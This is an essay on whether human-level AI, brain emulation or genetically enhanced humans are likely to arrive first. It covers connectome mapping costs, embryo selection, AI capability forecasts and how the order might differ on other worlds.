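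The method needs everything that embryo selection needs, plus reliable control over how human cells develop. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. By 2014, researchers had produced fertile mice this way, but from human cells they had made only cells resembling eggs and sperm. Branwen guessed that the procedure would cost $1 million to $100 million, and thought it might still be decades away. A laboratory would pay this only once, because it could use the final cell lines for many children. Those children would be less closely related to their parents than usual, and more closely related to one another.

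Mistakes are also harder to catch in repeated selection than in ordinary breeding. A breeder tests every generation as adults, so a mistake about which individuals are best shows up in their offspring. In the laboratory, only the last of the ten generations grows up. If the score is wrong, or becomes inaccurate as the genes recombine, nobody finds out until those children are old enough to take a test.

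Some evidence already suggests a problem with the scores. Gusev cites a study of the UK Biobank, a large health database, in which the effects of variants on the people who carried them had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. Taken literally, this means a gain in one generation could partly reverse in the next. Gusev thinks it more likely that the studies contain errors nobody yet understands. Either explanation would be a concern for anyone planning ten generations of selection.

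The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and ethics, also objects to the project itself, accusing ethicists and scientists in this area of raising ethical questions without seriously considering that a line of research might be morally wrong.

### Gene editing

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain doesn't depend on how many embryos the parents have. But the editor must know which variants *cause* differences in intelligence. A child usually inherits neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant with no effect can predict intelligence because it sits beside one that matters. Embryo selection can still use that variant, since the chosen embryo usually has both, but editing it alone would not change intelligence.

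The number of edits is also a problem. On Hsu's figures, a typical favourable variant adds about 0.15 IQ points, so a gain of 15 points would take about 100 correct edits and 60 points about 400. Someone who knew which variants had the largest effects would need fewer. According to Branwen, gene editing as of 2017 could safely make only a few changes per embryo, and each one risked damaging DNA elsewhere. Writing an entire genome from scratch would avoid the limit on edits, but Branwen estimated that it would cost roughly $1 billion. Both methods need computers to find the variants.

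Cloning is simpler because it copies an existing person's genes, so nobody needs to know which genes matter. Branwen thinks clones of the most gifted people alive might average three to four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. However, cloning can't go beyond the best donor, so it can't produce strong enhancement unless breeders use it to speed up another method.

### Drugs and implants

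Drugs require chemistry and careful trials, but no computers. They also work on adults, so a society wouldn't have to wait for a generation to grow up. However, there is little reason to expect large gains from them. A brain's abilities depend on a balance of many processes, especially during development, and if a little more of some simple chemical made healthy people much cleverer, evolution would probably have supplied it already. Correcting a deficiency is more promising. A reader commenting on *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book about superintelligence, puts the average gain from treating iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 IQ points. This kind of gain stops once everyone has enough iodine.

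Implants need electronics small and safe enough to put inside a brain, so a civilization that has good ones already has good computers. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that implants would produce superintelligence. Surgery is risky, eyes and ears already take in information very well, and the brain would still process it at its own speed. Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another is harder still, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Implants can help people with Parkinson's disease or paralysis, but restoring a lost function is much easier than raising a healthy person's intelligence.

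### Why nobody bred for intelligence before computers

Breeding is therefore the only method here that could produce strong enhancement long before computers. Plato already proposed breeding the guardians of his ideal city much as his contemporaries bred hunting dogs. Humans have farmed for about 10,000 years, or 400 generations, which is forty times as long as the ten-generation example takes. Yet no known society has bred people for intelligence for even three generations.

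The closest human attempts at breeding for intelligence were small and brief. In 1869 the Oneida Community, a religious commune in New York State, began letting a committee decide which members should have children together. The committee chose parents largely for their spiritual qualities, and the members had about 60 children before the experiment ended in 1879.

Breeding also requires someone to control who has children, and few people willingly give up that choice. Eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by controlling reproduction, often relied on force. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and later murdered at least 200,000 disabled people. Many of the victims were poor, ill or members of a despised group, and officials often had no sound evidence that their supposed defects were hereditary.

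The breeder's equation implies that such a programme could have achieved little. Suppose a state measured intelligence perfectly and prevented the lowest-scoring 1% of its people from having any children. The remaining parents would average 0.4 IQ points above the old mean, and with a heritability of 0.5 the next generation would gain 0.2 points. Large gains require excluding most people from parenthood, which would take far more coercion unless people accepted the restrictions freely.

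A ruler with that much power might not want clever subjects, since obedient ones are more useful to a tyrant. A programme that selected for obedience would change the population's values as well as its abilities. The benefits would also come late, because the first children need about twenty years to grow up, and whoever starts a 250-year programme will not live to see most of it.

Technical ease alone therefore doesn't determine which technology arrives first. A civilization also has to want the result and keep working towards it through wars, revolutions and changes of mind. If the chance of abandoning a programme were 2 percent each year, a civilization would finish a 250-year programme less than 1 percent of the time and a 30-year programme about 55 percent of the time. A species with short generations could finish sooner, so it would have a political advantage as well as a biological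 one.

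## Whether emulation or engineered AI is technically easier

Emulation and engineered AI both need fast computers, so a civilization that can attempt one can usually attempt the other. Which one it finishes first depends on what else each requires.

### Copying without understanding

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, Robin Hanson compares emulation to moving old software to a new machine. Suppose a firm depends on a program from the 1970s that nobody there can follow any more. It could write a replacement, but only after working out everything the old program does. Or it could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Whoever writes the emulator must know how the old *machine* carries out each instruction, but needn't know what the program is for. In a brain, the cells are the machine. The argument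 has three premises:

1. What a brain does follows from the states of its parts and the local rules by which those states change.
2. A computer can store the states and apply the rules without anyone knowing what they achieve together.
3. Finding the states and rules is easier than finding out how to build a mind.

The first premise is about as certain as anything in biology, and it should hold for any evolved brain. Bostrom accepts the general idea, writing in 2014 that emulation would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

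The comparison with software is weakest at the second premise. Engineers design computers with scale separation, so an emulator can ignore the fine detail, and they publish a manual listing the computer's instructions. Natural selection doesn't keep levels apart like this, because it can preserve any chemical side effect that helps an animal survive. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones thinks an emulation would have to include individual molecules, which would make it infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues don't go that far, but they think that details such as glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, ion concentrations and the diffusion of signalling molecules might matter. A civilization would have to understand each one that does matter before it could copy a brain. Some species may have brains with more clearly separated levels than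 ours, so the second premise could be true on only some worlds.

AI developers have found ways to build systems they don't fully understand, contrary to the third premise's assumption that people must understand a mind to build one. Bostrom noted that large amounts of computing power can partly replace insight. Genetic algorithms, for example, vary a set of programs at random and keep the best. The developers of today's language models write a training procedure instead of rules of grammar or reasoning, and nobody fully knows how the resulting network works. Evolution is the extreme case, since it involved no understanding at all and still produced brains. Any species that has a brain to copy therefore has evidence that a blind search can produce minds.

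This evidence doesn't show that the search takes little computation. Only a species that evolved intelligence can ask the question, so every such species will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, however unlikely that was. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites an estimate by Bostrom that repeating evolution on computers would take 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is the computation done in a year at one operation per second. The commenter estimates that $500 billion would buy about 10²⁰ FLOPS-years, which is 10 to 20 orders of magnitude too little.

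But a search can be much more efficient than evolution. A mutation changes an animal slightly, and the only feedback is whether that animal has more offspring. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, calculates which way to change each of the network's adjustable numbers to reduce the error, using roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. For a network with ten billion such numbers, the commenter thought this might reduce the computation needed by up to 10 orders of magnitude. Testing each candidate for an hour instead of a lifetime might reduce it by another five. Together, these reductions might close the gap or leave five orders of magnitude, depending on which end of Bostrom's range is right.

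Copying a mind probably takes less understanding than designing one by hand, but training one may take less than either, and this would be as true on other planets as on Earth.

### A working brain as proof

Emulators also know that their design works, whereas AI developers can spend decades on an approach that could never produce a general mind, with no way to know in advance. Emulators can check their model against the original, while AI developers have no working version to compare a failed system with. If a model of a fly's visual system responds wrongly, for example, researchers can compare it with a living fly and look for the faulty part.

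A working human brain proves that about 1.4 kilograms of tissue can think on roughly 20 watts, but not that a computer could copy it with a practical amount of resources. This evidence supports engineered AI as much as emulation. Every intelligent species has similar evidence in its own brains, so it favours emulation only where a species can measure those brains well enough to use them as a guide.

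### Neuromorphic AI as a by-product

Bostrom expects AI first because brain research is useful to AI developers before it is complete. Researchers trying to emulate a brain have to study how neurons compute and learn, and some of what they find will be general principles that also work outside a brain. AI developers can use each principle right away, while emulation researchers have to wait until every other part is ready. Bostrom named three principles that were already familiar in 2014: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Perhaps only a few more are missing. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives this link between the two technologies as a reason for caution about promoting emulation.

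In 2011 the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, held a two-day workshop on the question. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, shows that the participants also thought neuromorphic AI would likely come before emulation. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if de novo AI came first. Even so, they advised against speeding up emulation research, mainly because they expected it to bring machine superintelligence sooner. They admitted that their method of collecting estimates had many shortcomings.

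One person in that discussion objected that going from simulating a neuron to building an AI out of neurons should be about as big a step as going from making a transistor to building an ordinary AI, because having the part doesn't mean knowing how to assemble the whole. Another replied that evolution has already optimised neurons for making intelligence, and that brains show one way to put them together. Some parts of the brain are simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to simulate those first. Opinion at Bostrom's institute in Oxford gave the objection some support. The people there who knew most about neurobiology generally thought it would be hard to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation, while those who knew least thought it would be easy.

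Hanson's argument and Bostrom's are in tension, because the less understanding emulation requires, the less it can teach AI developers. A project that only photographed and traced neurons would give them an enormous wiring diagram and few principles. But emulation researchers also need the update rules, including those by which a brain learns, and AI developers would want a good general learning rule. These rules are likely to be among the last things emulation researchers discover. AI developers could then start using them at once, while the emulation researchers would still have to build them into a full model, scan someone and test the result.

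This argument depends on brains using principles that also work in other systems. If a species' brain consisted of thousands of specialised circuits with no common learning rule, AI developers could borrow little from it. Emulation would also be harder, because researchers would have to work out each circuit's rules separately.

### Doing what a brain does with less computing

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software. Running a detailed model of the brain in real time takes about 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 10,000 times as many.

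*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar comparison that Ray Kurzweil made in 2005. He estimated that an emulation would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second, based on 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second and 1,000 calculations for each. He thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does.

The two figures differ because simulating a device's parts takes more computation than doing the device's job directly. A computer can add two numbers in one step, but it would need many thousands of steps to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator adding them. The same holds for any device on any planet, unless the device already does its job with the least possible computation, and evolution is unlikely ever to have produced a brain that efficient.

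Part of the gap, though, comes from wasteful simulation. One of Carlsmith's methods counts 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 operations per signal, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The emulation figure also includes constant updates to idle synapses. If the software skipped these updates and used less precise arithmetic, the emulation might need only 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 300 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

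If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take about 27 years, and closing a 300-fold gap about 16. AI would arrive that much earlier than emulation if computing power were the only obstacle to either technology.

Finding the right software is another obstacle. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second covers only running that software, and finding it could take much more computing. If a program could learn as efficiently as a person, thirty years of experience at that rate would take about 10²⁴ operations, which an emulation running at 10¹⁹ operations per second uses in roughly a day. A developer could give a thousand failed designs thirty years of experience each with the computing needed to run one emulation for three years. But no known program learns from so little experience. Language models are trained on thousands of times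 more words than any person hears in a lifetime, so the computing actually required is much higher.

Neuroscience is more likely than computing power to be the last requirement met for emulation. If it is, cheaper computers won't bring emulation any sooner, but they will let AI developers try more designs.

### Tracing neurons by machine

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes emulation as a path to general AI that is independent of advances in machine learning. That is hard to reconcile with how researchers map brains. After software had traced the neurons in one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting its mistakes. At that rate, correcting a map of a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, equivalent to 150 million people working full-time for a year.

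Proofreading a map of a mouse brain costs far more than imaging the brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading.

An affordable human scan therefore has to wait for better machine learning, but that doesn't mean human-level AI comes first. Tracing software only has to follow a thin grey line through a stack of pictures, and it can do this superbly without being able to do anything else. The argument that AI comes first also has to assume that little further progress is needed to get from such software to a general mind. On Earth this may be roughly true, since neuron-tracing programs and language models are both neural networks trained by gradient descent. A civilization with some other method of recognising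 images might have excellent tracing software for centuries without knowing how to make it think.

Chemical labels could also make neurons easier to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues describe molecular barcodes, which label each neuron with its own combination of molecules. If a tracer loses an axon between two sections, the barcode shows which fragment in the next section belongs to the same neuron.

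A determined civilization could even trace the nerve fibres in a brain scan by hand. If one percent of a population of ten billion worked as tracers, they would finish a human-sized brain in about 18 months. Species with smaller brains or thicker nerve fibres would have less to trace. A civilization would have to do this only once, because it could copy the emulation onto as many computers as it had. But it might finish the tracing and then discover that the scan had left out something essential.

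### Paying for the work

People will pay for a program that translates clumsily or recognises most faces, even though it is far from a human-level mind, and the income can fund a better one. A partial emulation is much harder to sell. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compared emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilization had locked up its nanotechnology nearby, people could improve their lockpicks for years and still have no nanotechnology until the lock opened. Investors who want returns along the way will therefore tend to prefer AI.

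A difference in funding could outweigh a large technical advantage. If emulation took a tenth as much work as AI but received a hundredth of the money, and progress were proportional to spending, emulation would take ten times as long.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median probabilities were 50 percent for machine learning systems, 15 percent for brain simulations, 10 percent for other kinds, such as neuromorphic or quantum systems, and 20 percent that no such system would ever exist. Current investment influenced the answers more than views about which systems could be conscious. The experts thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of consciousness in principle, with a median probability of 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine learning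 systems. Machine learning would probably have had an even bigger lead if the question had been about ability instead of consciousness. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, and all the respondents were considering human investment.

Zanichelli and colleagues mention that doctors could use partial emulations to test treatments for brain disorders much faster than in patients. Caviola and Saad's respondents added that some people want to be uploaded themselves, which is a reason to pay for emulation without expecting a profit. A rich ruler afraid of death might fund it, and so might a religion that promised its members an afterlife on a computer. A partly capable machine is probably more useful than a partly copied brain in any civilisation. But the funding argument holds only if research money also follows usefulness, which depends on how a society is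 organised.

### Birds and aeroplanes

People who expect AI first often use flight as an analogy. The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903, but nobody can build a bird even now. No human-powered aircraft stayed up by flapping its wings until 2010, when students at the University of Toronto flew one for about 20 seconds.

The early history of flight also resembles neuromorphic AI. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders preceded the Wrights' aeroplane, studied storks and measured how much lift curved wings produce. The Wrights steered by twisting their wings, partly because they had watched birds do so. They borrowed a few principles from birds without copying their feathers, muscles or flapping.

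Flight proves that engineers *can* sometimes reproduce what an animal does before they can reproduce the animal. It is weak evidence that they usually will, because flight has an unusually simple theory. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ ρ v² S C

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing's area and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. An engineer can measure C in a wind tunnel and then make the wing larger or the aeroplane faster until L exceeds the weight. Nobody has an equation like this for intelligence. If thinking depends on a few principles, AI should follow the same course as the aeroplane. If it depends on a vast number of unrelated tricks, copying them all at once looks better, unless a training procedure can find them without anyone's help.

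Aviation also has a case in which copying was faster than designing. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East. Stalin ordered an exact copy the following year, and the Tupolev Tu-4 flew in 1947. Soviet engineers could copy parts without knowing why the Americans had designed them that way. The analogy to emulation is limited, though, because they were copying one metal aircraft as another with similar tools, while emulation has to reproduce living tissue in software.

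Aeroplanes also can't land on a branch, feed themselves or lay eggs, and engineers would not yet have reproduced a bird's flight if that had required all of these abilities. A civilization might likewise build AI that outperforms its own people at most paid work but falls short of them in some respects. Whether AI arrived before emulation could then depend on which abilities it needs to count as human-level.

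### Emulation built by AI

A civilization that gets AI first may get emulation soon afterward. Tracing neurons would become very cheap, and AIs could take over the neuroscience research. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected AI to speed up emulation for this reason.

Physical work would still take time. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks, no matter how intelligent the person or machine in charge is. The scan would also require building thousands of fast microscopes. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would test the whole process on mice first. These steps might take six months if everything worked the first time, but a year or more is more likely.

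Less advanced AI would also help emulation researchers, but this rarely changes which comes first. The AI would have to be good enough to solve the hard parts of neuroscience without yet being a human-level mind. Even then, the researchers would need months or years of laboratory work, and the AI would keep improving in the meantime. Emulation could still come first if the civilization paused AI development at that stage until the emulations were running.

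## How the order has fallen out on Earth

By December 2026, humans had not completed any of the three routes, but they were much closer to building human-level AI from scratch than to emulating a person or raising a generation with strongly enhanced cognition.

### Maps of small brains

Researchers have mapped much larger nervous systems since the roundworm connectome of 1986. The largest connectome so far, published in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a news release from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Software did much of the tracing, but the reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's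 *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

That works out at about half an hour per neuron. A mouse neuron is much larger and has more branches, and Schons estimates that proofreading one takes 40 hours or more. At that rate, proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest wiring map |
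|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 (whole nervous system) | Complete since 1986 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Scanned, with proofreading due to finish in 2026 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Brain in 2024, brain and nerve cord in 2026 |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain |

The cost of mapping a neuron has halved every five years on average, from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. For rodents, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to be $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. At the historical rate, going from $1,000 to one cent would take about 85 years.

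But the historical rate may be a poor guide. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If costs fell in proportion, a mouse neuron would cost about $13, close to the target, but a human neuron would still be more than a thousand times too expensive.

Recording living brains has progressed more slowly than mapping dead ones. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded at least 95 percent of any animal's neurons individually. Even in the roundworm, the best recordings cover about half the neurons when the animal is held still and less than a third when it can crawl. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no current software can follow its body as it twists. These incomplete recordings are one reason the worm's 40-year-old wiring diagram hasn't led to a faithful emulation.

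The zebrafish project may do better. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. Modellers will be able to check whether they can predict the recorded activity from the brain's wiring.

### Why the virtual flies are not uploads

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring map of a female fly's brain into a working model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model reproduced the brain activity that makes a fly feed and matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

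Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the San Francisco company connected this model to a simulated body. In the company's video, the fly follows a taste towards some banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter.

Its technical account is more modest. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and the model uses only a few of them. One type sets the speed and two others steer, while a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The simulated eyes have almost no influence on behaviour, and the model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

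Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain is faithful to the original. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained a neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. A randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's brain, because only the network between brain and legs was trained.

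Eon's fly also walks with the help of a trained controller, so its gait is weak evidence about its brain. Its feeding and grooming are better evidence, because Shiu's model had already produced the matching brain activity without a body.

After the connectome of the male fly came out, hobbyists connected it to the video games Doom and Beat Saber and to a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains why these are not uploaded flies either. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find have no working loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber fly was trained so heavily on one song that it hardly used its vision and could not play others. Some projects added a flexible neural network on top of the connectome or retrained the connectome itself, which makes the fly's own wiring irrelevant.

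A connectome leaves out details such as the strength and delay of each synapse, so even a careful modeller would have to estimate them. But the new map includes the nerve cord, so a future model could move its body using the fly's own motor wiring instead of a trained controller.

A model with as many neurons as a human brain can be even less faithful. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. They had to guess the wiring from one researcher's MRI brain scan, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses.

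### A field of fewer than 500 people

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation in 2025. Schons, who led their project, thinks a well-tested emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years with about $100 million of investment. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, gave the same range in May 2026, but one of its scientists co-wrote the report, so its forecast is not independent. Shiu, another co-author, owns shares in Eon.

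If emulating small animals works, Schons roughly estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the human one between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

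Even the central figure for humans looks optimistic, because elsewhere in the same essay Schons extrapolates from the mouse to estimate that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion. The first human emulation would probably also lack any one person's memories or personality, because researchers would combine data from many brains.

### A few IQ points for sale

Companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence. In 2025, Nucleus Genomics in New York began charging about $6,000 to compare a couple's embryos on predicted IQ and disease risk, and its competitor Herasight charged up to $50,000. No US federal law forbids this. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos this way, but *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some patients were getting their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company.

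Embryo selection services offer a gain of a few IQ points per child, and the children born through them are still very young. The first child known to have been selected as an embryo by polygenic score was born in 2020, and the parents were selecting for health.

Gene editing can't yet make the hundred or so changes that a gain of 15 IQ points might need. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, after trying to disable a single gene to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disease by correcting one letter of DNA in his liver cells, but the liver is much easier to reach than the brain. A clause that the US Congress first passed in 2015 also stops the US drug regulator from reviewing trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

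Brain implants mostly restore lost abilities. In 2023, a woman paralysed by a stroke used one to produce 78 words a minute by trying to speak, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Implants from the company Neuralink have let paralysed people move a computer cursor by thinking. None of these devices makes a healthy person more intelligent.

No generation of people with strongly enhanced cognition exists, and none could reach adulthood soon. Even if a laboratory perfected repeated embryo selection in 2027, the first children born from it would not turn 20 until about 2048.

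### The pace of AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The leading time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The earlier chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and the November update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

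An independent reanalysis suggests that the trend is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift the dates by only about five months.

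Benchmark tasks may also be much tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If that gap stayed the same, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

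Models also do worse on tasks that require judgement and can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates sharply in 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had shortened only slightly since the spring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

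Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

These dates depend heavily on one assessment. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the forecasters' own fastest model, the chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November had been less than 4 percent. The forecast changed this much in three months, so it could change again.

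AI's early revenue already far exceeds the budgets for brain emulation. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) noted that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year. On Schons's estimates, one year of that revenue would pay for a fly or fish emulation 25 times over, or for the first mouse emulation twice.

### Whether AI had to come first

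AI has not always had more money than brain emulation. In 2009 Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union promised about €1 billion to the Human Brain Project, which he founded. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, for a reported £400 million. When the Human Brain Project began, nobody had a complete wiring diagram of even a fly's brain. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without producing a faithful simulation of a human brain.

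Connectomics had a small budget, but a large one might not have helped much at first. If governments had given it $3 billion in the 1990s, about what they spent on the Human Genome Project, that would have paid for about 180,000 neurons at $16,500 each, roughly as many as a fly has. The price fell largely because machine learning took over most of the tracing, so connectomics would have struggled to get far ahead of AI.

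AI benefited from video games. In 2012, researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the current boom, on two graphics cards designed for gamers. Without a games industry to pay for such chips, researchers might have had to wait years for enough computing power to train neural networks. Emulation also benefits, since the Fudan researchers ran their simulation on the same kind of chips, and a modern gaming computer can run a model of a whole fly brain. Games probably sped up both technologies, though AI gained more because it could use the chips sooner.

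Internet text, by contrast, mainly helped AI. Developers of language models got a huge amount of writing that people had already typed and published for other reasons. Library books could have replaced some of it. Google had scanned about 25 million books by 2015. At 100,000 words each, that is 2.5 trillion words, roughly ten times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Without the web, progress would have been slower and more expensive, and someone would have had to scan the books before knowing how useful they would be.

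Luck could also have sped up brain emulation. Expansion microscopy uses a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. Nappies with such polymers were on sale in the 1980s, but nobody published the method until 2015. An earlier discovery could have made brain scanning cheaper decades sooner, although researchers would still have had to trace the neurons.

Luck could easily have changed the dates by a decade or more. But reversing the order would probably have taken several such changes at once, because emulation depends on machine learning and computing power that also advance AI.

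### How large the lead is

If the AI Futures Project and Schons are both roughly right, human-level AI will arrive about 20 years before the first human emulation. Even if the AI forecasts are ten years too early and machines match people only around 2038, AI would still be about ten years ahead, and Schons's date for emulation is more likely to be too early than too late. Enhancement couldn't overtake AI by 2038 either, because the enhanced children would still be too young.

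The order is therefore much more certain than the size of the lead. AI could help bring about emulation sooner, which would shorten the lead without changing the order.

A deliberate pause is the most plausible way for AI to lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align the systems they expect in 2027. AI would still be ahead after a pause of a few years, but might not be if the pause lasted until the 2050s while emulation and embryo research continued. If such a long pause has about a 5 percent chance, and AI doesn't stall for decades for other reasons, the chance that human-level AI comes first on Earth is at least 95 percent.

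## How often the order could differ on other worlds

Human-level AI will probably come first on Earth, but another civilization might have brains that are easier to copy, bodies that are easier to breed for intelligence, or a history that led its inventors to develop technologies in a different order. We have no alien brains to study, but animals on Earth at least show how much nervous systems can vary, and the separate histories of the Americas and Eurasia show how much the order of inventions can vary.

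### Brains that are easier to copy

Forecasts for Earth put AI about 20 years ahead of emulation, and the emulation date is more likely to be too early than too late, so 30 years is a reasonable round estimate of the lead. The cost of mapping a neuron has halved about every five years. If mapping were the last obstacle, a species whose brains were k times cheaper to map would reach emulation 5 × log₂ k years sooner, and k would have to be 64 to close the 30-year gap. Mapping probably isn't the last obstacle, so this formula probably overstates how much sooner emulation would arrive.

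Parrots and crows pack many neurons into small brains. A macaw has about 150 million neurons per gram of brain, compared with about 60 million in a human. At the macaw's density, a human's 86 billion neurons would weigh about 570 grams instead of 1,400, so microscopes would have 60 percent less tissue to image. Software would still have to trace the same number of neurons, through more crowded fibres, and tracing costs more than imaging. Dense packing would therefore make emulation only slightly easier, and it wouldn't affect progress in AI.

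Having fewer neurons would matter much more. A raven has about 2 billion, yet ravens can choose a tool and save it for use many hours later. If a species with 2 billion neurons per brain could run a technological civilization, its brains would be 43 times cheaper to map, which would bring emulation forward by 27 years. But its AI developers would also have a smaller brain to match. If the price of computing halved every two years, that would bring AI forward by up to 11 years, so emulation would have a net gain of about 16 years, or roughly half the lead.

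Nobody knows whether 2 billion neurons are enough for language and science. The number of neurons is also a poor guide to intelligence. African elephants have about 257 billion, three times as many as humans, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

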